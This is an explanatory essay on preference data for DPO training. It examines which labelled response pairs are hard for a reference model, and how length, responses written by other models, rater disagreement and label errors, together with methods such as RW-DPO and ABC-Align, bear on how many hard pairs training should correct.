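Chen and colleagues (2024) printed nine HH-RLHF training pairs with their reference margins under Pythia 2.8B. They chose three very hard pairs, three very easy ones and three that the reference model ranked wrongly by a small margin. The loss given for each pair is the DPO loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

| Group | Subject | Reference margin | Loss after training |
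|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | VPN services | −457.6 | 3.05 |
| Hard | Bath toys | −423.4 | 2.2 |
| Hard | Brainwashing | −418.7 | 0.95 |
| Easy | Twice-baked potatoes | +675.9 | 0.16 |
| Easy | Fondant icing | +562.1 | 0.052 |
| Easy | Margot Robbie films | +522.5 | 0.003 |
| Slightly wrong | Untuning a piano | −0.26 | 0.86 |
| Slightly wrong | Holidays in Austria | −0.28 | 0.19 |
| Slightly wrong | Receptionists' skills | −0.45 | 0.16 |

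In the VPN pair, the user asks about services, then decides to check a review site. The rejected response is "You're welcome." The chosen response gives about 150 words of further advice and recommends a particular service after saying that it cannot recommend any. A rater could reasonably prefer either. In the bath toy pair, the chosen response is a list of about 20 items that breaks off mid-sentence, while the rejected response is a complete paragraph about a bath horse and playsets.

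Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that the chosen responses in the easy pairs are generally indisputably better. The potato pair fits this description, since the chosen response describes the dish and the rejected one only asks what it is. The film pair fits less well, because the user asks three times for films and neither response names one.

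All three hard pairs finished above the starting loss of 0.693, so on average training moved the model towards the rejected response on these pairs. The VPN pair's loss of 3.05 corresponds to a relative margin of about −30 at a beta of 0.1, so the pair was getting worse rather than improving slowly.

The piano pair also moved the wrong way, although a gain of 0.26 would have corrected it. The user wants heavy things to put inside a piano. The chosen response jokes about a "dumpster fire piano", while the rejected one offers to make suggestions and warns about damage. Many people would prefer the rejected response, so this may well be a label error. The Austria and receptionist pairs finished far below the loss of about 0.68 that they needed at that beta.

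The margins printed for the easy pairs look wrong. The rejected potato response is a five-word question, or about ten tokens. For the margin to be +675.9, the response's log-probability would have to average below −67 per token. A model that gave equal probability to every token in Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 would average −10.8. Either the printed response is probably not the text the model scored, or the printed margin is incorrect. The VPN margin is believable, since it implies a log-probability of only about −2.5 per token for the long response.

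### How much of the difficulty is length

Only long responses can produce margins in the hundreds, so examples from the extremes exaggerate the role of length. Comparing summed with averaged log-probabilities over a whole dataset gives a fairer picture. These shares of hard pairs follow from the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report for the untuned Llama 2 7B:

| Dataset | Hard by summed log-probability | Hard by average log-probability |
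|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training split | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| SHP, test split | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 57.9% | 47.0% |
| Synthetic Instruct | 22.1% | 6.4% |

Averaging removes most of the hard pairs in Synthetic Instruct but only about one in seven in HH-RLHF, net of the easy pairs it makes hard. Length therefore cannot explain why the model still ranks nearly half the HH-RLHF pairs wrongly after averaging.

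If a pair is hard only because of length, its label is sound, so in principle training should correct it. The model's answers may not improve much, though, as with the autumn leaves pair. If the chosen response is longer in most hard pairs, a general shift towards long answers could also lower the loss on all of those pairs, even if the model had learned nothing about quality.

### Responses that another model wrote

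Chen and colleagues tracked models that were learning from text that other models had generated. According to the paper's appendix, the responses in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF came from three kinds of model, including one with 52 billion parameters.

UltraFeedback can have the opposite problem. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, estimated that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of its chosen responses. They judged strength by Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Suppose the chosen response deserves 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the model in training usually writes answers worth 9. The label is correct, but making the chosen response more likely could make the model worse.

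The 80% figure measures the quality of responses, not their probability. A strong model may assign low probability to a weaker model's phrasing, but it may also assign fairly high probability to simple text. If it assigns similarly low probabilities to both responses, the reference margin is near zero.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, provide a more direct measurement. They sampled new responses to UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts from several models and calculated the average size of the reference margin, ignoring its sign:

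| Who wrote the two responses | Llama 2 7B Chat as reference | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model itself | 32 | 120 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 159 | 176 |
| One by Gemma, one by Mistral | 226 | 228 |

For Llama 2, pairs that mix two outside sources have margins that are on average seven times as large as those for pairs of its own responses. When the margin is negative, a larger one is harder to correct. At a beta of 0.01, the loss on a hard pair with a margin of −32 must fall to 0.55 before the model ranks the pair correctly, while the loss on one with a margin of −226 must fall to 0.10. The averages don't show how many pairs were hard.

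In the Llama 3.2 column, pairs written by Gemma had smaller margins than pairs written by Llama 3.2 itself, so a model's own responses don't always give the smallest margins. In every case, margins were smaller when both responses came from the same source than when they came from two different ones.

Some pairs with an outside author are still well worth correcting. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built the CLAIR dataset by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer prompts and GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to the answers. The original answer became the rejected response, and the revision became the chosen one. In one example, the original states that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision changes this to three.

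Llama wrote the rejected response, so it probably gives that text a higher probability than the revision. If so, most CLAIR pairs are hard. This is an inference from how the team made the pairs. Yet CLAIR gave the best results of the four datasets they compared, all built on the same 32,000 prompts. One of the others used answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch as the chosen responses, which helps separate the effect of small revisions from the effect of a stronger author. With the team's own loss, training on CLAIR raised the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65%.

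One version of that loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Another, meant for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones, lowers both probabilities but widens the gap between them. It can correct the order of a pair without teaching the model to imitate a weaker answer.

### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Two answers to a factual question can differ in correctness, but also in tone, layout and length. A preference label doesn't identify which difference mattered. Huang and Goyal's measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), estimates how much of the total difference is the kind a developer wants:

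**DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + size of reference margin + 1)**

The reward gap is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. Suppose two pairs have a reward gap of 1. The first has an edit distance of 100 and a reference margin with an absolute value of 20, while the second has values of 500 and 200. The first pair's DCRM is nearly six times as high because the same improvement comes with far fewer other changes.

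The formula treats a reference margin of −200 the same as one of +200, so it does not separate hard pairs from easy ones. Edit distance also dominates the formula, since in Huang and Goyal's averages for Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 it is about 2 to 13 times as large as the reference margin. They left the two distances unscaled because they found them similar in most settings.

Across the trained models, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The reward gap alone correlated at 0.43, edit distance at −0.51 and the size of the reference margin at −0.55. The last correlation is almost as strong as that of the full DCRM formula. It fits the idea that large reference margins hinder learning, although datasets with large margins also differed in who wrote the responses.

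A more revealing experiment changed only the labels on a fixed set of response pairs. Each pair had one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. In one version, a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's in roughly 70% of pairs. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one, so about 30% of the labels differed between the two versions.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Reward model's labels | Gemma always chosen |
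|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.6% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval, raw | 10.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arena-Hard | 8.9% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 14.2% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval, raw | 15.3% | 21.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Arena-Hard | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.9% |

The fixed labels gave worse results in five of the six rows, and in four of them the model ended up worse than it started. When one source's responses are always labelled as preferred, their style predicts the label perfectly, so a model can lower its loss by learning the style alone. The trained models picked up Gemma's stylistic habits, such as using more emojis. Judged by the reward model, about 30% of the fixed labels are wrong, and all of these errors favour Gemma.

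### Divided raters

People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. AlpacaFarm has four votes on each pair, and Chen and colleagues' published results can be used to estimate how often the vote was tied. Their figures for summed log-probabilities are 13% to 14% lower for every model when they include ties. Tied pairs therefore make up 13% to 14% of the sample if the models got no credit on them, and more if the models got some credit.

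Ties would occur at this rate if about 82% of raters preferred the better response in each pair. The rate would be much the same if raters were evenly split on 35% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest. Training would have a clear majority preference to learn from every pair in the first case, but from only 65% of pairs in the second.

HH-RLHF has only one vote per pair, so ties cannot show how divided its raters were. If 82% of people would prefer one response, a single vote would still go to the other 18% of the time. These minority votes reflect the raters' real preferences, but training treats them exactly as it treats mistakes. Any dataset with one label per pair will have some of them among its hard pairs.

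UltraFeedback has a different problem. GPT-4 supplied its labels, so asking GPT-4 again would not reveal a consistent bias. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and ones that flatter the user.

### What one vote can reveal about an error

A developer who wants to remove label errors has to tell them apart from honest minority votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately anyone can do this. If the true split of opinion on a pair is known and the label had an even chance of being reversed, the error rate of the best possible guess about whether it was reversed equals the share of raters who hold the minority view. For a pair with 75% agreement, that guess is wrong a quarter of the time.

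Finding errors is harder still when they are rare. Suppose 10% of labels are reversed at random and 75% of raters prefer response A, but the label favours B. The probability that the label is a correctly recorded minority preference is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, and the probability that it is a reversed majority preference is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%. The label is therefore three times as likely to be correctly recorded as to be an error. An error becomes the more likely explanation only when more than 90% of raters prefer A.

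Recovering every error in a dataset requires much stronger agreement. Luo and colleagues show that the logarithm of the rater odds must grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 19,852 comparisons in their language-model test, this implies odds of about 20,000 to 1 on every pair.

Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means ordinary DPO, 0.5 means the pair has no effect, and 0 means training on the opposite label. The method starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of pairs whose relative margin has become clearly negative compared with the spread of margins across the data. It then trains further and repeats the process. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at exactly 1.

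A hard pair becomes suspect only if training pushes the model towards the rejected response. This happened with the VPN pair, so a method of this kind could treat it as an error even though its label is defensible. It could also wrongly flag the arithmetic pair from Gao and colleagues, which had a fairly high held-out loss even though its label is clearly correct.

### Tests with planted errors

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated comparisons, where they knew every true preference. Each comparison was a list of 10 or 50 numbers rather than text, and a weighted sum of those numbers determined how strongly simulated raters preferred one side. In one set of tests, the team reversed 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs where agreement was above a certain level. They reported two versions. One used settings tuned for the best predictions on clean labels and flagged any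 pair with a weight below 1. The other used fixed settings designed to reverse errors fully and flagged only pairs with a weight of 0.

| Minimum agreement on pairs with planted errors | Tuned: errors flagged | Tuned: flags that were errors | Reversal: errors reversed | Reversal: reversals that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 70% | 83% | 27% | 98% |
| 92% | 87% | 87% | 37% | 99% |
| 97% | 95% | 91% | 56% | 99% |
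| 99% | 98% | 94% | 85% | 99% |

The rise from 27% to 85% comes entirely from how obvious the planted errors were. Trimmed logistic regression, a simpler method that discards the comparisons a model fits worst, also found them. In the 97% row, it flagged 94% of the errors, and 95% of its flags were right. On data with no errors, however, it estimated the raters' preferences much less accurately than RW-DPO did.

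Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback pairs, after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. The errors were much harder to find:

| Labels reversed | Errors flagged | Other pairs flagged | Flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

In the 10% row, RW-DPO flagged about 610 of the 1,985 reversed labels, along with about 1,930 labels that had not been reversed. The flags are still better than chance, which would give 10%, 20% and 30% in the last column. They are far too unreliable to justify deleting pairs, so the team reduced the weight of suspect pairs without reversing them.

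The models trained with RW-DPO nevertheless wrote better answers than those trained with ordinary DPO. A reward model compared each model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the unaltered labels. With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO won 55.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 34.5%. Results from PLC-DPO, another 2026 method for noisy labels, suggest that error detection did not produce this improvement. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at picking out the reversed pairs to correct, yet its average win rate was 54.0%, nearly the same as RW-DPO's 54.1%. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been deliberately reversed.

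Reducing the influence of pairs that contradict the model may therefore improve its writing whether or not their labels are wrong. It did not make the models better at predicting preferences. With 30% of labels reversed, accuracy on clean test pairs was 61.2% for RW-DPO and 65.3% for DPO.

### Few trusted labels and many doubtful ones

Frankel and colleagues studied the related problem of training with a few trusted labels and many from a model with its own biases. Pooling all the labels introduces those biases. Methods that remove the bias completely rely on the small trusted set, so chance variation in that set limits them. ABC-Align adjusts the balance between bias and random error during training, accepting some bias when this reduces random error by more.

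In a simulation with 50 trusted labels and 5,000 from a biased labeller, the team split the test pairs at the median true reward difference. When the biased labeller was fairly accurate, ABC-Align outperformed methods that remove all bias mainly on the pairs with smaller differences. This makes sense because 50 labels are enough to learn the obvious preferences but leave too much uncertainty about close ones. The simulation had no language model, so these pairs would not necessarily be hard for a reference model.

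The team also trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, treating 5% of the original labels as trusted and reversing 10% of the rest at random. Implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs was 72% with ABC-Align, 67% with all the labels pooled and 64% with the trusted labels alone. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although the team describes the trusted ones as human. The team does not report results separately for small-gap pairs.

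One result from their reward-model tests suggests that some of the gain does not come from the extra labels. ABC-Align scored 71% even when the labeller was an untrained model that agreed with people only 50% of the time, compared with 66% for the trusted labels alone. Labels at chance level contain no information about preferences, so those 5 points must come from another effect of the method or from variation between runs.

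### Why real errors are harder to study

Planted errors are useful because researchers know where they are. In most of these tests, researchers placed them at random, so the errors were unrelated to the content of the responses. The other labels in the dataset contradict such errors, which helps a method find them.

Real labelling mistakes probably cluster. Tired raters may favour longer or more tidily formatted answers, and they are more likely to mislabel close pairs. If many labels share a mistake, a model can learn it as a preference, and the correctly labelled pairs then start to look like errors. Luo and colleagues simulated a mild form of this by concentrating the reversed labels on comparisons with one irrelevant feature. When 40% of labels were reversed this way, no method recovered the true preferences. The fixed Gemma labels are a similar case with real text.

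The tests also count every unaltered label as correct, although UltraFeedback surely contained some mistakes already. Any of these that RW-DPO flagged were counted as false alarms, so its true precision is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. Measuring the difference would require several careful raters to judge the flagged pairs. Their judgements would also separate mistakes from honest disagreement, which random reversals cannot do because they involve no raters.

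### What a 100% correction rate would mean

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and 10% of its labels are reversed. Before training, the reference model ranks 60% of the correctly labeled pairs and 60% of the reversed pairs according to people's true preferences.

| | Correct label | Reversed label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as easy | 540 | 40 | 580 |
| Counted as hard | 360 | 60 | 420 |

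The 60 pairs at the lower right count as hard because the model is right and the label is wrong. If training corrects every hard pair and keeps every easy one, the policy matches all 1,000 labels. It then ranks 900 pairs according to true preferences, up from 600, but 60 of the 420 changes replace a right ranking with a wrong one.

A policy that ranked all 1,000 pairs by true preference would correct 360 of the 420 hard pairs (a correction rate of 86%) and retain 540 of the 580 easy ones (a retention rate of 93%). On this dataset, a correction rate above 86% means that the model has learned some of the label errors.

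The ceiling falls as the reference model improves, because a better model makes fewer mistakes of its own and a larger share of its hard pairs are label errors. The table gives the correction rate of a policy with perfect judgement:

| Reference model's true accuracy | 5% of labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 86% | 73% |
| 80% | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 50% | 31% |

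With a strong reference model and noisy labels, correcting even half the hard pairs could be too much. These figures assume that labels are equally likely to be wrong on pairs the model ranks well and pairs it ranks badly. If raters and the model often make the same mistakes, fewer of the label errors are in the hard pairs, and the ceiling on how many of those pairs to correct is higher.

Label errors are still not enough to justify the correction rate of under 10% that Chen and colleagues found. About 53% of HH-RLHF training pairs were hard for Pythia 2.8B. Even if every reversed label fell on a hard pair, an error rate of 10% would account for only 19% of the hard pairs, and a rate of 25% for 47%. Errors alone would justify leaving nine in ten hard pairs uncorrected only if about 48% of all labels were wrong, close to the 50% expected from random labeling.
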